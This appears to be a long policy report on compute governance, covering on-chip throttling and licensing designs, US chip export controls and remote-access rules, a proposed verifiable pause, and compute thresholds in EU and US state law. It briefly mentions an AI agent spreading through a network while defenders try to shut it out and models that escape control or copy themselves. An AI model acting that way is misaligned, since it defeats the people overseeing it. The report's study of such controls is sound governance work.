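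- To lengthen the cache's response time, a small buffer holds each request for extra clock cycles.
- To reduce the cache's bandwidth, a counter limits how often it can send out data.
- To restrict shared memory, extra logic makes requests that would normally run at the same time take turns.

These methods resemble circuits that chip designers already use for other purposes. Intel, for example, restricts parts of a processor's cache so one program doesn't crowd out another. The researchers avoided changing the arithmetic units because that would have required a more invasive redesign.

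They tested the controls on a simulated Nvidia A100, from the generation before Hopper. The test programs performed matrix multiplication and attention, the main calculations in a language model, with dimensions taken from DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral. The table shows the percentage of performance lost in two representative matrix calculations when each resource fell to an eighth of its normal level, or when the response time became eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

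| Resource | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Added flip-flops | Clock cycles to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 80,000 |
| L2 response time | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | not given |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | 0 | about 5,000 |

The additions are small, although the count excludes other logic and the circuit that would verify the command. Switching takes one cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. It settles most slowly with the smaller cache, because data already in the blocked parts stays usable until the chip replaces it. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz they take only about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be negligible compared with the time needed to detect a threat.

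### Why prompts and answers respond differently

When a user submits a long prompt, the model can process its tokens together. The chip uses each group of weights it fetches for many tokens, so the cores keep reusing data from the cache. With a smaller cache, the chip discards some of this data too early and must fetch it again from main memory. A longer memory response time slows processing only a little, because the cores have enough other arithmetic to do while they wait.

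When the model generates its answer one token at a time, the chip does little arithmetic with each weight it reads, so the cores soon run out of other work and wait for data. A slower cache response therefore delays the answer, but a smaller cache hardly matters because there is less data to reuse.

Many servers combine these kinds of work or generate tokens for many users at once. The researchers varied the number of tokens in a batch from 128 to 4,096. Somewhere between 512 and 1,024, the other three controls became more effective than the longer response time. An authority that wanted to slow a busy server would have to choose the right control or combine several.

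Combining controls does not always help much. Two independent controls that each halved performance would together leave a quarter of it. Most pairs left more than that, because one bottleneck reduced the effect of the other. But when the researchers shrank the cache and also slowed main memory, prompt processing fell below a quarter of its normal speed, because the smaller cache meant the chip had to use the slower main memory more often.

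### What throttling can achieve

An 80% cut makes a task take five times as long. If a model normally produces 30 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about 17 seconds. Under the deepest cut to token generation, it would take about 83 seconds. The delay could matter if an AI agent were moving through a computer network while defenders tried to shut it out, but it would do almost nothing to stop a user who wanted one set of instructions for making a weapon. Ma and Forzani argue that the only way to regain speed is to switch to a weaker model, which would also reduce the danger, but a patient user has no need to switch.

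The controls were fairly good at slowing language models more than other software. The researchers ran six sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, and the memory controls generally slowed these far less than the language-model calculations. However, restricting shared memory also slowed a physics simulation, and turning off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

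This selectivity depends on how the chip's memory is used, and a harmful answer can use memory in the same way as a harmless one. On a server shared by many customers, reducing the L2 cache would slow everyone using the model on that chip. The shared-memory control could be narrower because it can act on individual cores.

All the slowdown figures come from simulation. For whole models, the researchers added up estimated times for the main calculations and left out smaller operations. They did not test training. They expect similar effects on newer GPUs, which have the same basic kinds of memory, but say the exact figures may change.

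The tested design also does not include a way to detect dangerous use. The command could come from a classifier on the chip or from an outside authority whose signature the chip would verify, but the design includes neither.

### Selectivity and mistakes

The four designs differ most in what sets them off and what stops when somebody makes a mistake.

| Design | What it limits | What sets it off | Effect of a mistake |
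|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Total use of one chip | The licence runs out | All work on the chip stops |
| Embedded off-switches | Total use of one chip | The blocks' allowances run out | All work on the chip stops |
| Fixed-set links | Number of chips working together | Nothing, as the limit is always active | Jobs too large for the group slow down or fail |
| Dynamic throttling | Access to fast memory | A command after somebody detects danger | AI work slows by up to 80%, most other work by less |

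None of these methods can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one of the same size. A fixed set at least doesn't restrict small jobs, and throttling leaves most other software usable. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would inspect the work, so it could apply more specific rules, but it is still a research project.

Licensing acts slowly, so if a regulator refuses a renewal by mistake, the owner may have days or weeks to appeal before the chips stop. The same delay makes licensing almost useless against an attack that lasts an hour. Throttling could respond to such an attack almost immediately, but it gives an honest user no warning.

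A throttled chip keeps working, and the authority can restore its full speed at once. In a large training run, however, the other chips often have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose a danger detector raised false alarms as often as Kimpson's current-sensing program, once every 8.8 hours per chip, and each alarm slowed a chip for ten minutes. In a cluster of 29,000 chips, about 550 would be slow at any moment, and the whole run might slow to about a fifth of its normal speed. That false-alarm rate is very uncertain, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also warns that alerts too rare to matter on one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands.

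A broken connection to the authority has opposite effects on throttling and licensing. An attacker who blocks a throttling command sent from outside the data centre leaves the chip running at full speed. Verifying signatures stops the chip from accepting forged commands but does not ensure that real ones arrive. With offline licensing or embedded off-switches, a chip that loses contact eventually stops working. This protects against thieves, but a long communications failure could also shut down a hospital's computers.

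## What is the case for using compute as a safety lever?

Licences, link limits and throttles are worth building only if controlling chips is a good way to control AI development. The first argument for controlling chips is that somebody has to make, ship, house and power them, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them abroad in minutes.

According to Ansari, compute is a convenient target for rules because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect the runs. Sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers. The amount of computing can be measured, so a rule can specify it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues add that very few companies can make the chips, so rules for those companies affect everyone who buys from them.

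### Finding, withholding and counting

Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Such sites are hard to hide. The example training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 29 megawatts before cooling, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, according to Ansari.

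Electricity use also gives a rough estimate of the computing done. A site that draws 29 megawatts for 100 days uses about 70 million kilowatt-hours. An inspector who assumes 1,000 watts and an average of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip would estimate 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips were 2.5 times as fast on the same power, the true total would be 2.5 × 10²⁶, so the inspector needs to know which chips the site uses. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training.

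Withholding chips affects only future sales, because buyers keep the chips they already have. It also works much better against training than against use. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about a terabyte and just fit in the memory of one server with eight H200s. A government that wants to stop a dangerous model by withholding chips therefore has to act before anyone has trained it.

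Compute is easy to count in principle, but usually nobody outside the company developing the AI has counted it. Ansari reviews the European Union's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing, and finds that all three relied on the developers' own figures. Even with a trustworthy count, it would still be unclear how well compute predicts danger.

### How few companies make the chips

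Chip manufacturing is extremely concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC's factories need to print the finest patterns on silicon. Barnett adds that a handful of suppliers make the fast memory that AI chips need.

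Chip design is more open. Nvidia leads, but AMD, Google and China's Huawei design rival chips. Most designers own no advanced factory, so they rely on TSMC or one of its few competitors to make their chips. A government that can influence those factories can therefore influence the designers too.

Concentrated chip production helps only if manufacturers know who their real customers are. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, even though TSMC was in a friendly jurisdiction and subject to American rules.

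In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules for chip factories, so companies' own checks no longer settle whether a Chinese designer's advanced chip needs an export licence. Samsung and TSMC then halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. If that report is right, two manufacturers interrupted supply to several designers within days, as the concentration argument predicts.

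### How export controls cap a chip

Export controls are the largest real-world test of withholding compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its 2022 and 2023 controls limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". They are meant to hold back a rival, and they do nothing to slow a careless developer in the United States, where most AI chips are.

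The 2022 rules restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of the arithmetic speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, so the slower links evidently did not prevent large training runs.

In 2023 BIS dropped the test for links and relied on a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The example chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, scores

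*TPP = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000*

Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long. Multiplying the speed by the number of bits cancels this out, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score just by quoting the speed for longer numbers.

The 2023 US export rules set a limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about half that, or 15% of the H100's. This made the H20 a poor chip for training, but it is good for inference because it reads its memory slightly faster than the H100 does.

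BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets a limit on memory speed. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but a chip with a TPP of 40,000, 2.5 times as fast as the example, would not.

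An exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China and seven other places. These conditions concern supply, military users and unauthorised access, and do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

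### Licences for 879,868 chips

The case-by-case policy could have let many AI chips into China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million there and BIS approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The figures come from normally confidential licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published in November 2026.

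The approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as having Chinese military backing, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted "any serious national security review" (Korea JoongAng Daily). Nvidia said the licences had strict conditions and limited volumes.

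None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China, so it is unclear how many arrived in between.

If all the approved chips were delivered and each were as fast as an H100, they would equal about 6% of the global stock that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. They could carry out about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. There would also be six times as many of them as the estimated number of chips smuggled to China in 2024. A change in licensing policy could therefore matter more than smuggling, and better tracking would not address it.

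Witnesses at a House hearing in January 2026 doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that wider access to American chips could greatly strengthen China's AI and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The rules of October 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that selling chips to Chinese-headquartered companies requires a licence wherever those companies are located, according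 to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

The November rule deals directly with renting. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million at one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

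The limit of 12 million TPP equals 750 of the example chips, at 16,000 each. TechCrunch reached the same figure for H100s and H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is fairly strict for training, since 750 such chips averaging 40% of their peak speed would take almost 13 months to do 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. It is loose for use, since the same chips could run about 94 copies of a terabyte-sized model.

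The exporter has to know who the data centre's customers are. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership. This mostly means checking company records. A customer might rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. Commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, are exempt.

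Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has already cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell Ultra chips. The cancellation is direct evidence that the rule affected access, although Moonshot may find other chips.

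The rule could still face legal challenges. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted whether those powers already covered it (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules already covered some of these rentals.

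American policy has also been inconsistent. In the week that BIS restricted renting the equivalent of more than 750 H100s to Chinese companies abroad, Congress disclosed that it had approved selling almost 880,000 chips to companies inside China. Anyone measuring the effect of the controls has to say which ones were in force and how many chips got through.

### What a lag would prove

People often judge export controls by how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Effective controls could produce a lag, but so could many other things, such as American developers having more money, more experienced researchers or better data. If Chinese models were nine months behind both before and after the controls, the controls might have achieved nothing, or they might have stopped China from catching up.

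A short lag would not prove that the controls had failed, either. They have always had gaps, and chips bought before a ban continue to work after it. CSIS reports that DeepSeek built competitive models with chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. It concludes that controls can delay Chinese AI development but not decisively block it. DeepSeek's success is better evidence that controls cannot block development than that they can delay it, because it does not show how much sooner the company would have succeeded with unlimited chips.

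The lag of open models behind closed ones reflects what companies choose to release as well as how many chips they have. A company can train a strong model and keep its weights private, or publish an older model while it uses a newer one itself. The lag still matters for safety because it indicates how long the world has between the appearance of a dangerous ability and the day anyone can download a model that has it.

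Better evidence would come from developers' decisions. If Chinese companies cut the size of their training runs soon after a rule took effect, while similar companies elsewhere did not, the rule would be the likely cause. Moonshot's cancelled lease is one such case, but a single lease is weak evidence about a whole industry. Researchers would also need to know how much compute each Chinese model took to train and where the chips came from.

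### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

The AI Overwatch Act, Mast's bill in the House, would limit the administration's discretion by letting Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). That version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years.

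Accounts of the later version differ. On 1 December Lau and colleagues wrote that the updated bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, but three days later Eastland wrote that the ban would last at least 18 months. The difference matters because Blackwell might no longer be the best chip available when an 18-month ban ended. According to Eastland, the bill would also restrict remote access, which could give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

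The Match Act applies further up the supply chain, to the machines that make chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026. Under the version Eastland describes, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then impose controls on their companies' equipment too. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but they would now need American permission.

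That concession matters because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance. A ban on new machines alone leaves existing production running, but withdrawing engineers and spare parts could gradually reduce it. ASML has told investors that it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has a strong financial interest in how officials use the permission.

### A slowdown that rivals could check

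Export controls keep chips from a rival, whereas an agreement to slow or pause AI development would need the rival's cooperation. Chips would be useful in such an agreement mainly because they can be counted.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments both decided that the next generation of models was too dangerous to train. Neither would want to stop without evidence, beyond the other's word, that the other had stopped too. Inspectors could interview researchers, but a government could hide some of them. Finished models are even harder to check. Barnett points out that training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Inspectors have a realistic chance of finding the chips themselves, because chips are bulky, expensive and made in few places.

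Barnett describes an agreement with these main parts, taken from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues:

- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses the chips for banned training.
- Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to those data centres.
- Governments restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less compute or on scattered chips.

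Each country would enforce the rules at home and let other countries check its compliance. People could continue using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous, so companies and the public would keep most of the benefits they already had. That would make the agreement easier to accept than one that shut down all existing models.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare a pause with taxation, where the law defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it in advance, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A ban on large training runs likewise needs a clear limit, a way to stop violations and a way to find those that happen anyway, and each of these depends on the others. Chip records could help with all three, but a government still has to act on what inspectors find.

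If the two countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they could use a simpler method that Barnett suggests, in which states power down or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no electricity. This requires no new security technology and hardly any access to secrets. But it would stop ordinary use of AI, so governments would probably consider it only in an emergency.

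Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. But chips are harder to account for than missiles because civilian companies own and use millions of them. The example run needs only about 0.2% of the world's AI chips, so inspectors could account for almost all chips and still miss enough for the run. The cheater would have to bring those chips together, however, which intelligence agencies or power meters might detect.

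A government that truthfully denies having a secret training programme may still refuse to let a rival inspect its military data centres, where one could be running. Barnett proposes satellite images, analysis of power supplies and purchase records as partial substitutes for inspection. These could show how large a site is and roughly how many chips it could hold, but not what the chips are doing.

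The same infrastructure would support milder policies. A government that wanted developers to move more slowly, or to use certain safety methods in large training runs, would also need to know where those runs were. Barnett accepts that the infrastructure would be much less useful to governments content with legal liability or company safety reports.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* argues that governments may later want to stop AI development and find that they no longer can. Barnett does not claim that they should stop it now. The paper rates 15 developments by how hard they would be to reverse.

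| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a dangerous model that can run and copy itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training across scattered clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
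| Possible | Defeated chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasons behind them are plausible. Finding 100,000 chips that have dispersed among small owners would be slow and expensive, but a determined government could recover some of them, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm that thousands of people have read.

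None of the five developments in the top row is a failure to control hardware. Barnett's plan requires keeping track of chips, but tracking alone cannot keep the option open. A government with a perfect chip registry could still lose the option if a company trained a dangerous model in a registered data centre and somebody copied the weights.

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. But uncertainty about a deadline could justify acting at almost any time, so the argument is persuasive only if early action has few drawbacks. Some of the recommendations probably have few, such as counting large stocks of chips and sharing the locations of big data centres. Others could have more than Barnett acknowledges. For example, if governments limited direct sales to small buyers and encouraged them to rent from large cloud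 companies instead, universities and small companies that want their own machines, for privacy or to save money, would lose out.

The cloud recommendation also fits badly with the November rule. Barnett wants chips in a small number of large data centres, where officials can find them and providers can see who is renting. Chinese developers were already using such data centres in South-East Asia. The rule pushes them out, and if they move to chips inside China, American officials will know less about what they are training. Limiting their compute may be worth that loss of information, but it could make an agreement with China harder to check.

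### Whether the controls build up China's own industry

Critics of the controls argue that they encourage China to make its own chips, which would make the supply less concentrated and weaken American influence over it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly said controls could push countries such as China towards alternative hardware. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but others without that interest make the same argument. CSIS writes that Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in the domestic chip companies Biren and Moore Threads.

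Supporters reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy aims at "self-reliance" and restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese ones become more capable. On this view, China would keep developing its own chips even if it could buy American ones, and would use the American chips until its own were ready.

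The licensing records provide some evidence for the supporters' case. In six months, companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, which they would be unlikely to do without strong demand. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Chinese developers also leased American chips abroad. If Chinese factories could already supply enough good chips, their customers would have less reason to buy or lease American ones.

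All of this evidence is about demand at one point in time, while the critics' prediction is about supply several years later. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 has to buy a domestic chip or do without, so the controls give domestic designers customers and money to improve their chips. The benefit may take years to appear, because new manufacturing processes are slow to develop. The critics could therefore be right about the long run even if China still depends heavily on American chips today.

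Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese alternatives, so much depends on controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many of those alternatives Chinese factories can make. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast said that without foreign tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably will not be able to for years, but he was promoting the bill and offered no production figures. If the equipment controls hold, Chinese chipmakers will not quickly produce advanced chips, even with money and eager customers. If the machines or their spare parts get through, the demand created by the chip controls could end up financing a competitor.

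Several years of figures on Chinese output, especially the number of working AI chips made each year and their performance, would help settle the dispute. A rise after 2022 would not be enough by itself, because the government was already subsidising the industry. Researchers would have to compare the rise with the growth that earlier investment would have produced on its own, and that comparison is as uncertain as the one behind the lag in models.

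A large Chinese chip industry would complicate an agreement to slow AI development but not necessarily rule it out. Inspectors would have more factories to watch and would need access to those in China as well as TSMC's. Barnett recommends letting chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future inspections. But the agreement Barnett proposes requires China's consent, and years of being denied chips and chipmaking equipment may make its government less willing to agree.

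## Does the amount of compute still show how dangerous a model is?

Barnett's proposed agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. The compute thresholds in existing laws are milder. A developer that trains a model with more than a certain number of operations takes on extra duties, such as testing the model or reporting accidents. Lawmakers chose compute partly because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable, but better training methods are now weakening that link.

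### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

Two American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The compute total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish basic information when releasing it, including its intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert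 an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties in California. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Only these large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

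New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law but stricter deadlines and fines. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer can be fined $3 million for a repeat violation.

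In July 2024, Hooker wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ and that the European rule would affect only a handful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. The number added each year also keeps growing, so regulators could end up with far more models than they have staff to examine.

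### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend compute thresholds with a series of correlations. Training with more compute lowers a model's error on test data. A lower error usually comes with more abilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or it malfunctions. Each correlation is loose. Some abilities appear in jumps, and the harm depends on who is attacking and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

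They still prefer compute as a first filter, mainly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and so would know in advance that the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the European line. Cloud companies can help check the figure without seeing the model or its data. The line also spares small developers, because crossing it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

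Regulators use similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological assessment. The EU imposes special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without first showing that any of them is harmful.

Because the filter is crude, Heim and Koessler would attach only modest duties to it, such as notification and testing. The test results would then determine which expensive safeguards a model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a way to select models for closer attention. A threshold used this way wastes some time and money when it catches a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because that model may never be examined.

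### Hooker's objection

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". No government had explained why it set its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than another number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so such predictions could hardly have justified the choice. Hooker adds that some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised personal data, occur in models far below either threshold.

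Small models often outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. Hooker found a growing number of such cases on a public leaderboard of open models and attributes them to cleaner data and better training techniques.

These comparisons are based on the number of weights, but the laws use the number of operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as training 180 billion weights on 670 billion tokens. A small model trained on much more text may therefore have used nearly as much compute as the large model it beats. Both examples are far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a filter at that level would not distinguish between them.

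Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a poor measure of danger but defend it as a way to choose which models to examine. Hooker's evidence weakens this narrower claim only if dangerous models can stay below the threshold, which could happen in four main ways.

### Needing less compute each year

Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of months until it has fallen tenfold is

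*12 × ln 10 / ln r*

Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). The table also includes two rates in between.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | 25 months |
| 6 times | Intermediate value | 15 months |
| 16 times | Intermediate value | 10 months |
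| 60 times | High end of Barnett's range | 7 months |

An ability that first appears in a model covered by California's law could therefore appear in an exempt model between seven months and two years later. After the same interval again, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could have it, and that model would also be well below the European threshold.

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of twenty, which matters because the policy depends heavily on this rate. Part of the difficulty is deciding when two models have the same ability, since a model trained with less compute can match an older one on a popular test and still be worse at other work. The nine-month halving time for image classifiers, equivalent to about 2.5 times a year, would be slower than any rate in the table. But even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

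Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, which regulators can follow, and not as evasion. A developer that used less compute with the same methods would get a weaker model. They also report that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run, so counting it, as the American states do, hardly changes the total.

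### Thinking for longer

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute at inference. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough compute at inference.

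Making many attempts at a single problem can take little compute. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 500-token answer, so 10,000 attempts take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish them in half an hour. But repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer. That is easy for code that either runs or crashes, and much harder for a biological weapon, where each check might need a laboratory.

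Extra inference also stops helping at some point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the example of a GPT-4-level model run with 100,000 times the usual inference compute, most of which it might not be able to use well. Researchers raise this limit by improving the models, which takes time. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, people may be able to produce them only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

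Adding inference to the legal total would be awkward because the total would then depend on how people use the model. A model below the threshold could cross it after a customer ran a very long task, even though its weights had not changed. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers adding a second, lower training threshold for some systems, which would avoid this problem but cover more models.

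### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student can become nearly as capable as the teacher while using much less training compute, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains.

Suppose a teacher model has 400 billion weights and took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, like the model in the earlier inspection example. It generates a trillion tokens of text, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A student model with 8 billion weights then trains on that text, which takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the teacher's training compute. A note in the preamble to the EU Act suggests counting the compute used to produce synthetic training data. Even with the 8 × 10²³ FLOP for generating the text included, the student's total is under a tenth of the European threshold.

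The EU has another way to cover such a model. Fenwick points out that Article 51(1)(a) of the Act lets officials classify a model as high-impact using "indicators and benchmarks", whatever its training compute.

New York tried to address distillation directly. An early bill in the State Senate treated every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 kept this rule only for distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 rewrite dropped the rule.

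The lost clause would have exempted the student in the example anyway. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the student would cost about $34,000 to train and another $560,000 in teacher output, well below the clause's $5 million threshold, which buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The December version also required the teacher's compute to cost more than $100 million, so a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP, at $70 million, would not have counted as a frontier model. Thresholds in dollars become looser as chips get cheaper, because the same money buys more compute.

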